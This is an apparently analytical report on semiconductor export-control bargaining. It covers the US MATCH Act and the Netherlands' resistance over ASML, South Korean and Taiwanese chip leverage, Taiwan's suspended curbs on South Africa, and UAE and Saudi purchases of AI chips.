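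The bill combines two kinds of restriction. The first bars listed tools from all of China, except existing fabs that foreign companies own. The second applies to plants that make advanced chips, plants of Chinese toolmakers, and plants of certain companies, which Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. These plants could receive nothing that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction, including foreign products with any American content and any product containing a chip presumably made with American technology. A Dutch or Japanese machine too old to be on the list could therefore still be barred from SMIC.

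Both restrictions cover servicing as well as sales. The definition runs from installation and repair to software updates, remote troubleshooting and training.

The April text gives officials 60 days to list the tools and plants. Talks with allied governments start immediately. After 150 days, officials must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has adopted controls with the same practical effect, or name the countries that have not. For exports from those countries, they "shall issue regulations" that claim jurisdiction over the machines, restrict the use of American components in them, or do both. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an allied government is taking concrete steps to comply. The act expires after five years.

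An ally that complied after the deadline would have no guarantee of getting its authority back, because American officials "may" lift the controls but do not have to. If the officials lifted the controls and the ally later weakened its own rules, they would have to reimpose the controls.

These deadlines address a weakness in the American position during the earlier talks, when Biden's officials were reluctant to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) against ASML. A legal duty to act makes the threat more credible because American negotiators could not easily withdraw it. The bill's supporters intend this, and *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the office of a Democratic cosponsor, lists "Leverage for Diplomatic Negotiations" among the bill's merits. Officials keep some discretion because they decide whether an ally's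 controls have the same practical effect as American ones.

### From committee to the defence bill

The bill began to change within weeks. A substitute text for a committee meeting on 22 April replaced the 60-day list with a 90-day review (US House of Representatives, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, another amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperature. In June Baumgartner himself offered a milder version for the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026).

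| Provision | April bill | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tools and plants | Within 60 days | Within 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to export listed tools to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | Policy of denial | Licence required |

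The June draft changes servicing less than it appears to, because it also requires officials to certify each year that they or their allies review servicing applications under the same presumption of denial as exports.

Other parts of the June draft are stricter towards allied governments. The draft would treat an ally as having weakened its controls if it loosened its "licensing administration policies or practices". The Dutch government could therefore be found to have weakened its controls by approving too many applications, even if it left its regulations unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also write directly to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties for violations. ASML would then have to weigh those penalties itself, whatever the Dutch government advised.

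In July, members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other China-related chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a danger to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated.

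Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that this text includes the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies may currently sell to China. It is unclear from his description which deadline survived. News reports still gave it as 150 days in late November, five months after Baumgartner had proposed 240. If the president signed the bill on 24 December, the shorter period would end in late May 2027 and the longer one in late August.

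Hours before the final text came out, the Dutch had some reason to hope for a delay. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. The release of the text made that unlikely. On 9 December Congress had not yet voted on the bill, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that it would pass within days. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, put the chance of adoption at more than 90 per cent, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026).

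Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament the same day that the Trump administration might not carry out the MATCH Act even if it became law, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). The administration did refuse to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, but that was a regulation the executive could withdraw by itself. The MATCH Act would require repeated reports to Congress, so ignoring it would be harder to hide.

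### The Dutch campaign

By mid-May the Dutch government had called the American approach undesirable and insisted on keeping control of its own export policy, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). It preferred to assess licences case by case and warned of harm to ASML and to relations with China.

In June Sjoerdsma took these objections to Washington, where he met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. He agreed that China's military should not obtain sensitive technology, but said that "cooperation by force" was undesirable (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). On the same visit he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains. The Dutch had delayed signing until the EU was on board. They might have held out longer to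 bargain for changes to the bill, but van Gerven mentions no attempt to do so.

Dutch criticism sharpened in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. He said the government's immediate aim was to get Congress to separate the MATCH Act from the defence bill, because attaching it had made early adoption much more likely.

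According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Sjoerdsma also planned to raise the subject with EU trade ministers the following Monday. Ten Dutch members of parliament submitted a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that week that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. This diplomatic support fell well short of using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which van der Lugt had hoped member states would consider.

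On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would write to Congress, as the Dutch lower house had already done, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma then left a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for two days of talks in Washington. By the time he arrived, the negotiated text was public and the separation he had wanted had not happened.

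### Arguments instead of threats

Dutch officials argued from sovereignty and economic interest and warned of consequences, but none of these statements includes a threat to withhold machines, spare parts or servicing from American customers, or to loosen Dutch controls on China. When the Dutch government warns that the bill could speed up Chinese toolmaking, for example, it is predicting an outcome, not promising to bring it about. Washington therefore has to judge whether the prediction is right, but not whether The Hague would follow through.

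Officials may have said more in private, but a secret threat to stop sales to TSMC or Intel would have been no more credible than a public one.

American law already guards against a milder form of retaliation, in which the Dutch loosen their own controls. If the Dutch removed an older immersion model from their control list, the model would lose its exemption from the zero de minimis threshold, and the United States would regain jurisdiction over its sale to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government would lose its authority over the licences, and ASML would probably sell no more of the machines to those customers.

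The Dutch could also have refused to cooperate in enforcement, or asked the EU to prepare countermeasures in case the bill passed. Neither step would have required ASML to stop serving its main customers. Neither appears in the public record, which suggests that the government prioritized good relations with the people it was trying to persuade.

### Japan's position

The bill applies to Japan on the same terms. China has bought most of its immersion machines from ASML and some from Nikon, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*. IO+ names Canon and Tokyo Electron as other companies the bill could affect. Canon sells older kinds of lithography machine, so the ban on shipments to particular plants would probably hurt it most. Tokyo Electron is more widely exposed because the April text lists etching and deposition tools as well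 as scanners.

Dutch ministers spoke publicly about the bill almost every week from mid-November. European news reports from the same period mention Japan as a target of the deadline but quote no Japanese minister or executive. The Japanese government may have objected privately, left the Dutch to take the lead, or decided that it could accept the bill. The reports do not show which of these happened, and they do not rule out Japanese threats.

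The bill's design gives Japan some reason to settle by itself. Officials would list the countries that had failed to comply and extend American controls only to exports from those countries. If Japan matched the American limits and the Netherlands did not, only Japan would keep control of its own licensing. Japan also need not fear that ASML would take Nikon's remaining Chinese customers, because American controls would cover ASML's machines too. The same is true for the Netherlands if it complies and Japan does not. Each government can therefore give way without handing sales to the other's companies, which makes a joint refusal harder to sustain.

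### ASML's revenue from China

According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, which is about €10.8 billion. In December 2026 IO+ put China's share at about a fifth but did not say which period this covered.

Advance orders make these figures a poor guide to how much ASML depends on China. If a Chinese chipmaker needs ten scanners a year for three years but expects a ban, it may buy all thirty in the first year. ASML's Chinese sales then triple that year and fall to nothing the next, although the chipmaker's need for scanners has not changed. An estimate of what a ban would cost ASML would be far too high if based on the first year's sales, and zero if based on the second's.

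IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Their purchases reduced what a later ban on sales could achieve. They also raised ASML's revenue while the bill was still a possibility, much as the slow introduction of the Dutch controls did in 2023.

Customers can stockpile spare parts, but servicing also requires ASML's engineers and software updates. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and that, without maintenance, the share of working chips from Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. This makes the servicing clause more important than the ban on new machines, at least for the next few years.

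ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. On 2025 figures, the lost revenue would be roughly €4.6 to €4.9 billion, more than two-fifths of ASML's sales in China. That is a lot for maintenance alone, so the estimate may include new machines that customers would not buy without a service contract. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites an earlier estimate, from the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, that a ban on both selling and servicing would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. ASML had expected no material effect from the Dutch controls of 2023, but the possible loss from a servicing ban is large enough to explain why the prime minister became involved.

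### Whether a ban would slow China or speed it up

The sponsors argue that allied exports undo much of the effect of American controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multi-patterning to make advanced chips with them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in April that ASML planned to start shipping more DUV machines to China in the autumn (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*). The sponsors also argue that the bill would put American toolmakers under the same rules as their foreign competitors, which may sell certain products in China that American companies may not.

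ASML's reply is about the longer term. Dassen said in October that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. This is plausible, because a Chinese fab that can buy a Dutch scanner has little reason to risk its output on a domestic one. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers a captive market, and engineers on working production lines could report faults to them. But ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, and China was developing its own lithography machines before the bill existed.

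The drafters seem to have anticipated part of the objection. The April text includes all Chinese toolmakers among the restricted plants, and the June draft requires officials to consider light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints. A Chinese company building a scanner would have more customers but might be unable to import the parts it needs. No estimate yet compares the two effects. Both sides may be right, but over different periods. If Chinese fabs lost access to ASML's engineers in 2027, they could make fewer chips in 2028 and still have a good domestic scanner sooner than otherwise.

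The difference in timing also matters for Dutch leverage. A ban that worked as the sponsors hope would show Washington that it can use ASML's position without Dutch consent, while one that worked as ASML fears would weaken that position. The April text also creates a risk for ASML because it compares Chinese and foreign tools as of the day the law takes effect. ASML could remain barred from the market even after Chinese competitors began selling equally good machines. The June draft removed the reference to that date.

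### Who softened the bill

The order of events makes it hard to establish that the Dutch influenced the changes to the MATCH Act. The committee had replaced the 60-day list by 22 April, before the Dutch government objected in May. Baumgartner's milder draft gave allies more time and a role in drawing up the list, both of which a seller state would want. But it is dated 16 June, about a week before reports of Sjoerdsma's meetings in Washington. His visit therefore cannot have caused these changes, though Dutch diplomats could have lobbied quietly before then.

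Several of the amendments also served American interests. For example, removing the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools probably helped Lam Research at least as much as any foreign company. The June draft forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. It also states that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice. American toolmakers that feared losing more sales to foreign rivals would have wanted both clauses. Gallego complained in December that the bill was too broad, and IO+ does not report that he mentioned the Netherlands.

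Dutch influence would be easier to recognise in a change that the Dutch wanted and American companies did not. The clearest example would have been the removal of the clauses that extend American jurisdiction to Dutch machines, which were the Dutch government's main complaint. Those clauses remained in the June draft, and McGuire's account of the final text suggests that some version of them has survived. The other Dutch request, to keep the bill out of the defence legislation, also failed.

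A year earlier, Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, another proposal to tighten chip exports, and got it removed from a defence bill with the support of the White House, according to The Business Times. The comparison suggests that a domestic company allied with the president has more influence over such a bill than a foreign government with a chokepoint. But Nvidia's influence also had limits. In December 2026, after a scandal over the possible smuggling of its chips to China, the defence bill included two measures aimed at chip exports as well as the MATCH Act. The scandal also strengthened support for the whole package, so the Dutch were arguing against the MATCH Act at a bad time, even though the scandal had nothing to do with ASML.

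## Case record: South Korea and Taiwan

The final text of the MATCH Act still spares existing foreign-owned chip plants in China, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix own several of these plants, but the two companies need separate American permission to bring in equipment, and Washington has been less willing to give it since 2025.

South Korea and Taiwan both make parts of AI accelerators that American companies cannot get in sufficient quantity elsewhere, and both rely on the United States for their defence. Neither appears to have publicly threatened to withhold those parts from American customers. Taiwan announced chip restrictions against South Africa in 2025 but suspended them two days later.

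### Korean plants between two governments

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes flash in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. DRAM, the type used in HBM, is a computer's working memory. Flash, also called NAND, keeps data when the power is off. The Chinese plants produce large volumes, though not of the companies' most advanced products, and need regular upgrades to keep costs down. SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian plant from Intel for $9 billion in 2020 and took control shortly before the American controls began, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

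Washington can hurt Samsung and SK hynix by holding up American machines. Beijing has jurisdiction over their plants in China, and more than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026). *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a draft rule that would require Beijing's approval to export a technique for bonding wafers together in flash chips. The rule could disrupt the companies' reported patent deals with Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading flash maker. A Korean company might then need an American licence for its machines and a Chinese one for part of its chip design.

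### From open-ended exemptions to yearly licences

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it allowed Samsung and SK Hynix to keep supplying their plants there for a year. In 2023 it made the exemption open-ended by giving the plants validated end-user (VEU) status, which let American suppliers ship most items without a licence for each delivery.

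The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew this status on 29 August 2025, objecting in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. BIS intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) gave the companies 120 days from 2 September, until 31 December. BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

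Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, warned that the change could let Chinese memory makers take business from Korean ones unless Washington also acted against YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*.

Washington then approved chipmaking tool shipments to the Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China for all of 2026, as The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported. These annual licences limit how much equipment suppliers can ship. They spared the companies an immediate crisis, but chipmakers plan production lines years ahead, and Washington can now seek concessions at each renewal. 권 reports that on 9 December 2026 the companies were still waiting for their 2027 licences.

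### Delay and hedging

Tran presents the exemptions as a success for South Korean strategy. In this account, South Korea is a "technological swing state", a country with advanced technology and close ties to both the United States and China that can gain influence by putting off a firm choice between them. Too much pressure from Washington might push South Korea towards Beijing, while Chinese pressure might make Korean companies comply more fully with American controls. Both powers therefore have a reason to accommodate Seoul while it remains uncommitted.

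Tran compares the exemptions to *real options*, the finance term for rights to postpone an investment until more is known. Suppose an upgrade in Wuxi would earn $400 million if American machines keep arriving and lose $400 million if they stop, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Investing today would gain nothing on average. If the company can wait until it knows the outcome, it invests only in the good case, and the average gain is $200 million, minus the cost of waiting. The exemptions gave Samsung and SK Hynix about three years to make such decisions. But Washington could cancel the exemptions at any time, so they were worth less than an option with a fixed term.

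It is harder to show that hedging won the exemptions. TSMC also had an exemption for its Chinese operations and lost it on the same date, although Taiwan was not offering to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing. A simpler explanation is that in 2022 American officials did not want to disrupt the output of allied companies. South Korean diplomats may still have obtained better terms or an earlier decision, but Tran does not compare the Korean exemptions with TSMC's.

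Tran also lists South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as part of Seoul's response to signs in mid-2025 that the exemptions might end. But the rule came before those signs, and the Trump administration had already abandoned it. Tran's account of the exemptions ends with the possibility of revocation, so Tran does not test the strategy against what happened next.

If Tran were right about Washington's incentives, the revocation should have made South Korea a more difficult partner. Two months later, President Lee Jae Myung hosted Donald Trump on a state visit, and in November the two governments published the terms of an investment deal. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) commits South Korea to investing $150 billion in shipbuilding and $200 billion in other strategic sectors. Seoul also promised to buy $25 billion of American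 military equipment by 2030.

South Korea got a lot in return. Washington set a 15 per cent tariff rate for most Korean goods and agreed that Seoul would not have to provide more than $20 billion a year for the investments. It also approved Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines and supported a process leading to civil uranium enrichment. The fact sheet does not mention equipment for the plants in China. Seoul may have decided that submarines and lower tariffs mattered more. But it got them in exchange for investment and arms purchases, and nothing in the document suggests that keeping its distance from Washington helped.

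The promise to Seoul on chip tariffs weakened during the negotiations. Under an earlier announcement, South Korea was to fare no worse than "any other country", according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. The November text promises terms no less favourable than those in a future agreement covering at least as much chip trade as South Korea's, "as determined by the United States". Taiwan was the obvious candidate for such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, points out that this gives South Korea parity with its competitors but no exemption from the tariffs. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, described the aim in similar terms in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be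 disadvantaged* (2026).

### A New York factory in exchange for machines in Dalian

SK Hynix tried a more direct bargain in 2026. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash plants in Marcy, New York, on condition that Washington let SK Hynix expand in Dalian. The company argued that it needed revenue from Dalian to help pay for the American plants.

Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times, starting in late August. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that at the first meeting, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his under secretary for export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, seemed excited about the investment. In late October, however, Kessler was still refusing to allow more American tools into China to upgrade or expand capacity. SK Hynix would also have needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on investment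 in China, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce to decide.

Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December, before Washington had granted or formally refused the licences. A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to remove obstacles to the plan. One source in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) said a slowdown in the flash market also contributed to the decision. Prices of all flash products had fallen in November.

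The fall in prices makes the withdrawal difficult to interpret. SK Hynix may have carried out a threat to leave when Washington refused its terms, or it may no longer have wanted the factory. Either way, Kessler did not change position with $45 billion at stake, which suggests that the department responsible for licences gave high priority to keeping the tools out of China. The episode also suited Beijing. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's state-run *Global Times* urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

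### South Korea's leverage from scarce HBM

South Korea has a much stronger product in HBM, since its two companies make about four-fifths of the world's supply. In July 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that customers wanted 60 to 100 per cent more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026, and that no producer would have meaningful new capacity by then. He described "near-chaotic lobbying", including by foreign governments on behalf of their industries (Moon 2026, *South Korea's SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). He expected those governments to start pressing Seoul directly.

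In the bargaining models, such a shortage should help the seller. An American company that loses its Korean HBM cannot simply order more from Micron, whose output other customers already want. South Korea could also make a threat without having a Chinese customer, because a producer with a long waiting list can delay one delivery and sell the same chips to someone else. However, most of the largest buyers are American. Seoul could favour one American company over another, but it could not easily punish the United States as a whole without leaving chips unsold, because American rules restrict HBM sales to China.

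Chey called memory prices during the shortage "abnormal" and said they had to come down, or new competitors would enter the market and other governments might retaliate. SK Hynix responded by bringing forward the opening of its next Korean plant from May 2027 to February 2027. The extra capacity would protect the company's customers and reputation, but also reduce the scarcity that gives South Korea its leverage.

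Washington meanwhile used the industry's success as grounds for new demands. Lee (2026), in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'*, cites an industry source who said in July that the United States wanted a share of these profits because American demand had helped produce them. That is thin evidence of an official demand, but in November the US Trade Representative publicly made a related complaint, objecting to state support for a new chipmaking hub in south-western Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $300 billion). It proposed tariffs that would bring the total on Korean goods to the 15 per cent agreed in 2025, and warned that the rate could reach 25 per cent if talks did not ease its concerns about an oversupply of chips.

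South Korea did not give way on this point. President Lee defended state support for industry, and the trade ministry said that Seoul was unlikely to change its policy (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). The proposed duties exclude chips covered by a separate American tariff law. American dependence on Korean memory could explain this exclusion, because a tariff would raise costs for American data centres if Korean producers could sell the same chips elsewhere at full price. But Washington may just have wanted to deal with chips under the other law. In early December Trump was still threatening tariffs of up to 300 per cent on companies that did not build plants in the United States (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

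No Korean official seems to have publicly linked HBM deliveries to tariffs or to the licences for the Chinese plants. The newspaper column *Why is Korea an indispensable ally of US?* (Park, 2026) counts HBM among South Korea's contributions to the alliance, along with the largest American military base overseas. Seoul can use that argument to ask for better treatment without threatening anyone. This resembles the Dutch approach and depends on how much the US administration values the alliance.

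### Taiwan and the demand to move production

Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, but it has no good alternative to its American customers. Only Chinese companies could buy advanced processors on a similar scale, and American export rules restrict what TSMC can make for them. TSMC also needs Dutch and American machines to keep its fabs running. Even if these obstacles disappeared, Taiwan would be selling advanced technology to a government that claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. It would also risk losing access to weapons from the United States, its main supplier.

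The United States would suffer badly from a stoppage too, because Nvidia has nowhere else to take most of its orders. Many Taiwanese regard this dependence as a "silicon shield" because it gives other countries a strong interest in preventing an attack on the island. The shield works only while the factories are in Taiwan, so a demand to move production is also a demand to give up part of what Taiwan hopes will protect it.

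Lutnick made that demand publicly in a television interview in September 2025, proposing that American plants make half of the chips for the American market. He argued that the United States could defend Taiwan better if it had its own supply. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied on 1 October that her negotiators had never agreed to a 50–50 split and would not do so.

Under a trade deal reached in January 2026, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and the Taiwanese government was to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. TSMC had already pledged $165 billion for Arizona, so the investment figure overstates how much Taiwan conceded.

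The chip tariff terms also reward companies for moving production to the United States. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant there, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the special tariffs on chips. After the plant opens, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company whose plant can make 100,000 wafers a month could then import the equivalent of another 150,000 a month free of those tariffs. If it used the whole allowance and ran the plant at full capacity, it would make 40 per cent of its wafers for the American market in the United States.

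Lutnick's target was also 40 per cent, but of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain. Cheng said in February that moving that much would be impossible. The tariff formula requires much less, because it counts only chips for the American market and a company can exceed its allowance by paying the duty. Taiwan avoided an even split and any fixed limit on what it makes at home, but it accepted an incentive that could still move a good deal of production over time, especially if the duties are high.

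The deal also matters to South Korea, whose own chip tariff terms depend on what Washington gives a seller of comparable size. Taiwan's bargaining can therefore help South Korea, but American officials can also cite Taiwanese investment when they ask Samsung and SK Hynix to invest more.

### Taiwan's restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan has openly tried to use chips as leverage only once, in a dispute with South Africa over Taiwan's diplomatic status. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had downgraded and renamed Taiwan's representative offices and wanted the main one to move from Pretoria to Johannesburg. Taiwan believed South Africa was acting under Chinese pressure.

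On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exporters would need prior approval to ship 47 products, including integrated circuits, to South Africa. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called it the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry against a country closely allied with China. Two days later, the foreign ministry said it had asked for the measure to be suspended because South Africa had agreed to talk, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025).

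The restrictions never took effect, although some news reports described them as already in force. The economics ministry had to publish its notice in the Cabinet's gazette two months before the controls could begin (Taipei Times, 2025), but it had posted the notice only on its own bulletin system. The controls could not have started before late November, and Taiwan withdrew the threat before any exporter had to apply for approval.

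The threat may have worked to a limited extent, since South Africa agreed to talk within two days. But this was a small concession, and Taiwan suspended the restrictions before securing the status of its office. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) gives another reason for the suspension, a reported concern that political interference could damage confidence in TSMC. BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) similarly interpreted it as discomfort with using chips in diplomatic disputes. Both explanations could be true, because South Africa's offer gave Taiwan a dignified way to stop.

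China's foreign ministry said that the measures would have no substantial effect on South African industry and would backfire. But South Africa might have found it hard to replace all the Taiwanese chips it used. Its car industry needs automotive chips, and even Chinese carmakers bought only about 15 per cent of theirs from domestic suppliers, according to Chinascope. South Africa could still have tried to buy Taiwanese chips through distributors in other countries, and an approval requirement for direct shipments would not easily have prevented that.

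### What stopped each government

| What the seller could withhold | From whom | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Korean HBM | American accelerator companies | American retaliation on tariffs, equipment licences or defence; restricted sales to China |
| Korean investment in American plants | US government | Washington's refusal to trade it for equipment in Dalian |
| Taiwanese advanced processors | American chip designers | No other large customer; dependence on American arms and foreign machines |
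| 47 Taiwanese products, including chips | South Africa | South Africa's offer of talks; reported concern for TSMC's reputation |

South Africa was a tempting target because it buys too few of Taiwan's chips for restrictions to reduce Taiwan's revenue much, and it does not help defend the island. But customers elsewhere had reason to worry, since TSMC's business depends on companies trusting it with products they cannot quickly move to another manufacturer. A government that interrupts supply over the name of an office might do so again over something else. The potential damage to its reputation limits Taiwan even against countries that cannot retaliate effectively, and that damage would be greater in a dispute with the United States.

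South Korea has somewhat more freedom to act than Taiwan because it can legally sell ordinary memory to China and has no territorial dispute with Beijing that would rule out closer ties. But its companies have more to lose from American equipment controls, and China is becoming a less dependable alternative because YMTC is competing harder for flash customers and Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders substantially.

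## Case record: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia bargain over AI hardware as buyers. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sold to either country, largely because officials feared that the chips would end up serving China. By November 2025 a state-backed company in each country had permission to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for the Emirati government and two Emirati companies.

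Both countries could offer money, energy and help against Iran. They also had long-standing ties to Chinese technology companies, which they loosened as they gained access to American chips.

### The F-35 sale

The UAE had faced a similar choice before, over fighter jets. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, it agreed to buy up to 50 American F-35s as part of an arms package worth about $23 billion. The Biden administration continued to pursue the sale but asked for safeguards, because its officials worried that Huawei's equipment in the Emirati mobile network could help China collect information about the aircraft.

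In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, limits on how it could operate the jets, and cost. The same month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. Because Emirati officials gave several reasons, it is unclear whether a compromise on Huawei alone would have saved the sale. The Rafale was a real alternative even though it lacks the F-35's stealth, because France could deliver it in quantity and did not object to Huawei.

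### G42 and Microsoft

No comparable alternative existed for AI chips. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, used Chinese hardware and owned shares in Chinese companies when the United States extended its chip licensing to the Gulf in 2023. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In early 2024 the company said it had sold its shares in Chinese companies.

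Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, taking a minority stake and a seat on the board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave the U.S. and UAE governments binding security assurances. According to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, the Biden administration supported the partnership while tightening its controls on chips.

G42's break with China brought it a powerful partner, Microsoft, and some chips, but not general access to chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that, under licences from the Biden administration, it had built computing capacity in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 accelerators, or about 6,800 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, issued a year after G42 had turned away from its Chinese suppliers, still put the UAE under a national quota.

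G42 wanted far more chips than any quota would have allowed. Xiao spoke of a worldwide network running on 300 to 500 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, when all AI data centres drew an estimated 21 gigawatts, according to Lawfare. Each gigawatt takes hundreds of thousands of chips. No supplier could meet that demand, but a company with such plans had good reason to choose the one with the largest output.

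### The campus agreement of May 2025

Trump administration officials believed that the quotas held down American companies' revenue and market share abroad (the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*). During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement under which the UAE would invest in American data centres and align its security regulations with American ones (KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

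The UAE also announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned as the largest such site outside the United States. Its main project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

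Washington did not issue the first licences under the agreement until the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that later rounds would depend on how Emirati investments progressed. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's best chips at the time.

### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched an AI company called Humain in May 2025. Humain had no Chinese equipment to remove, but it still had to reassure Washington. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said it would not buy from Huawei. The fund also owns Alat, which invests in electronics manufacturing. A year earlier, Alat's head had made a broader offer, saying the company would give up its Chinese partnerships if the United States asked.

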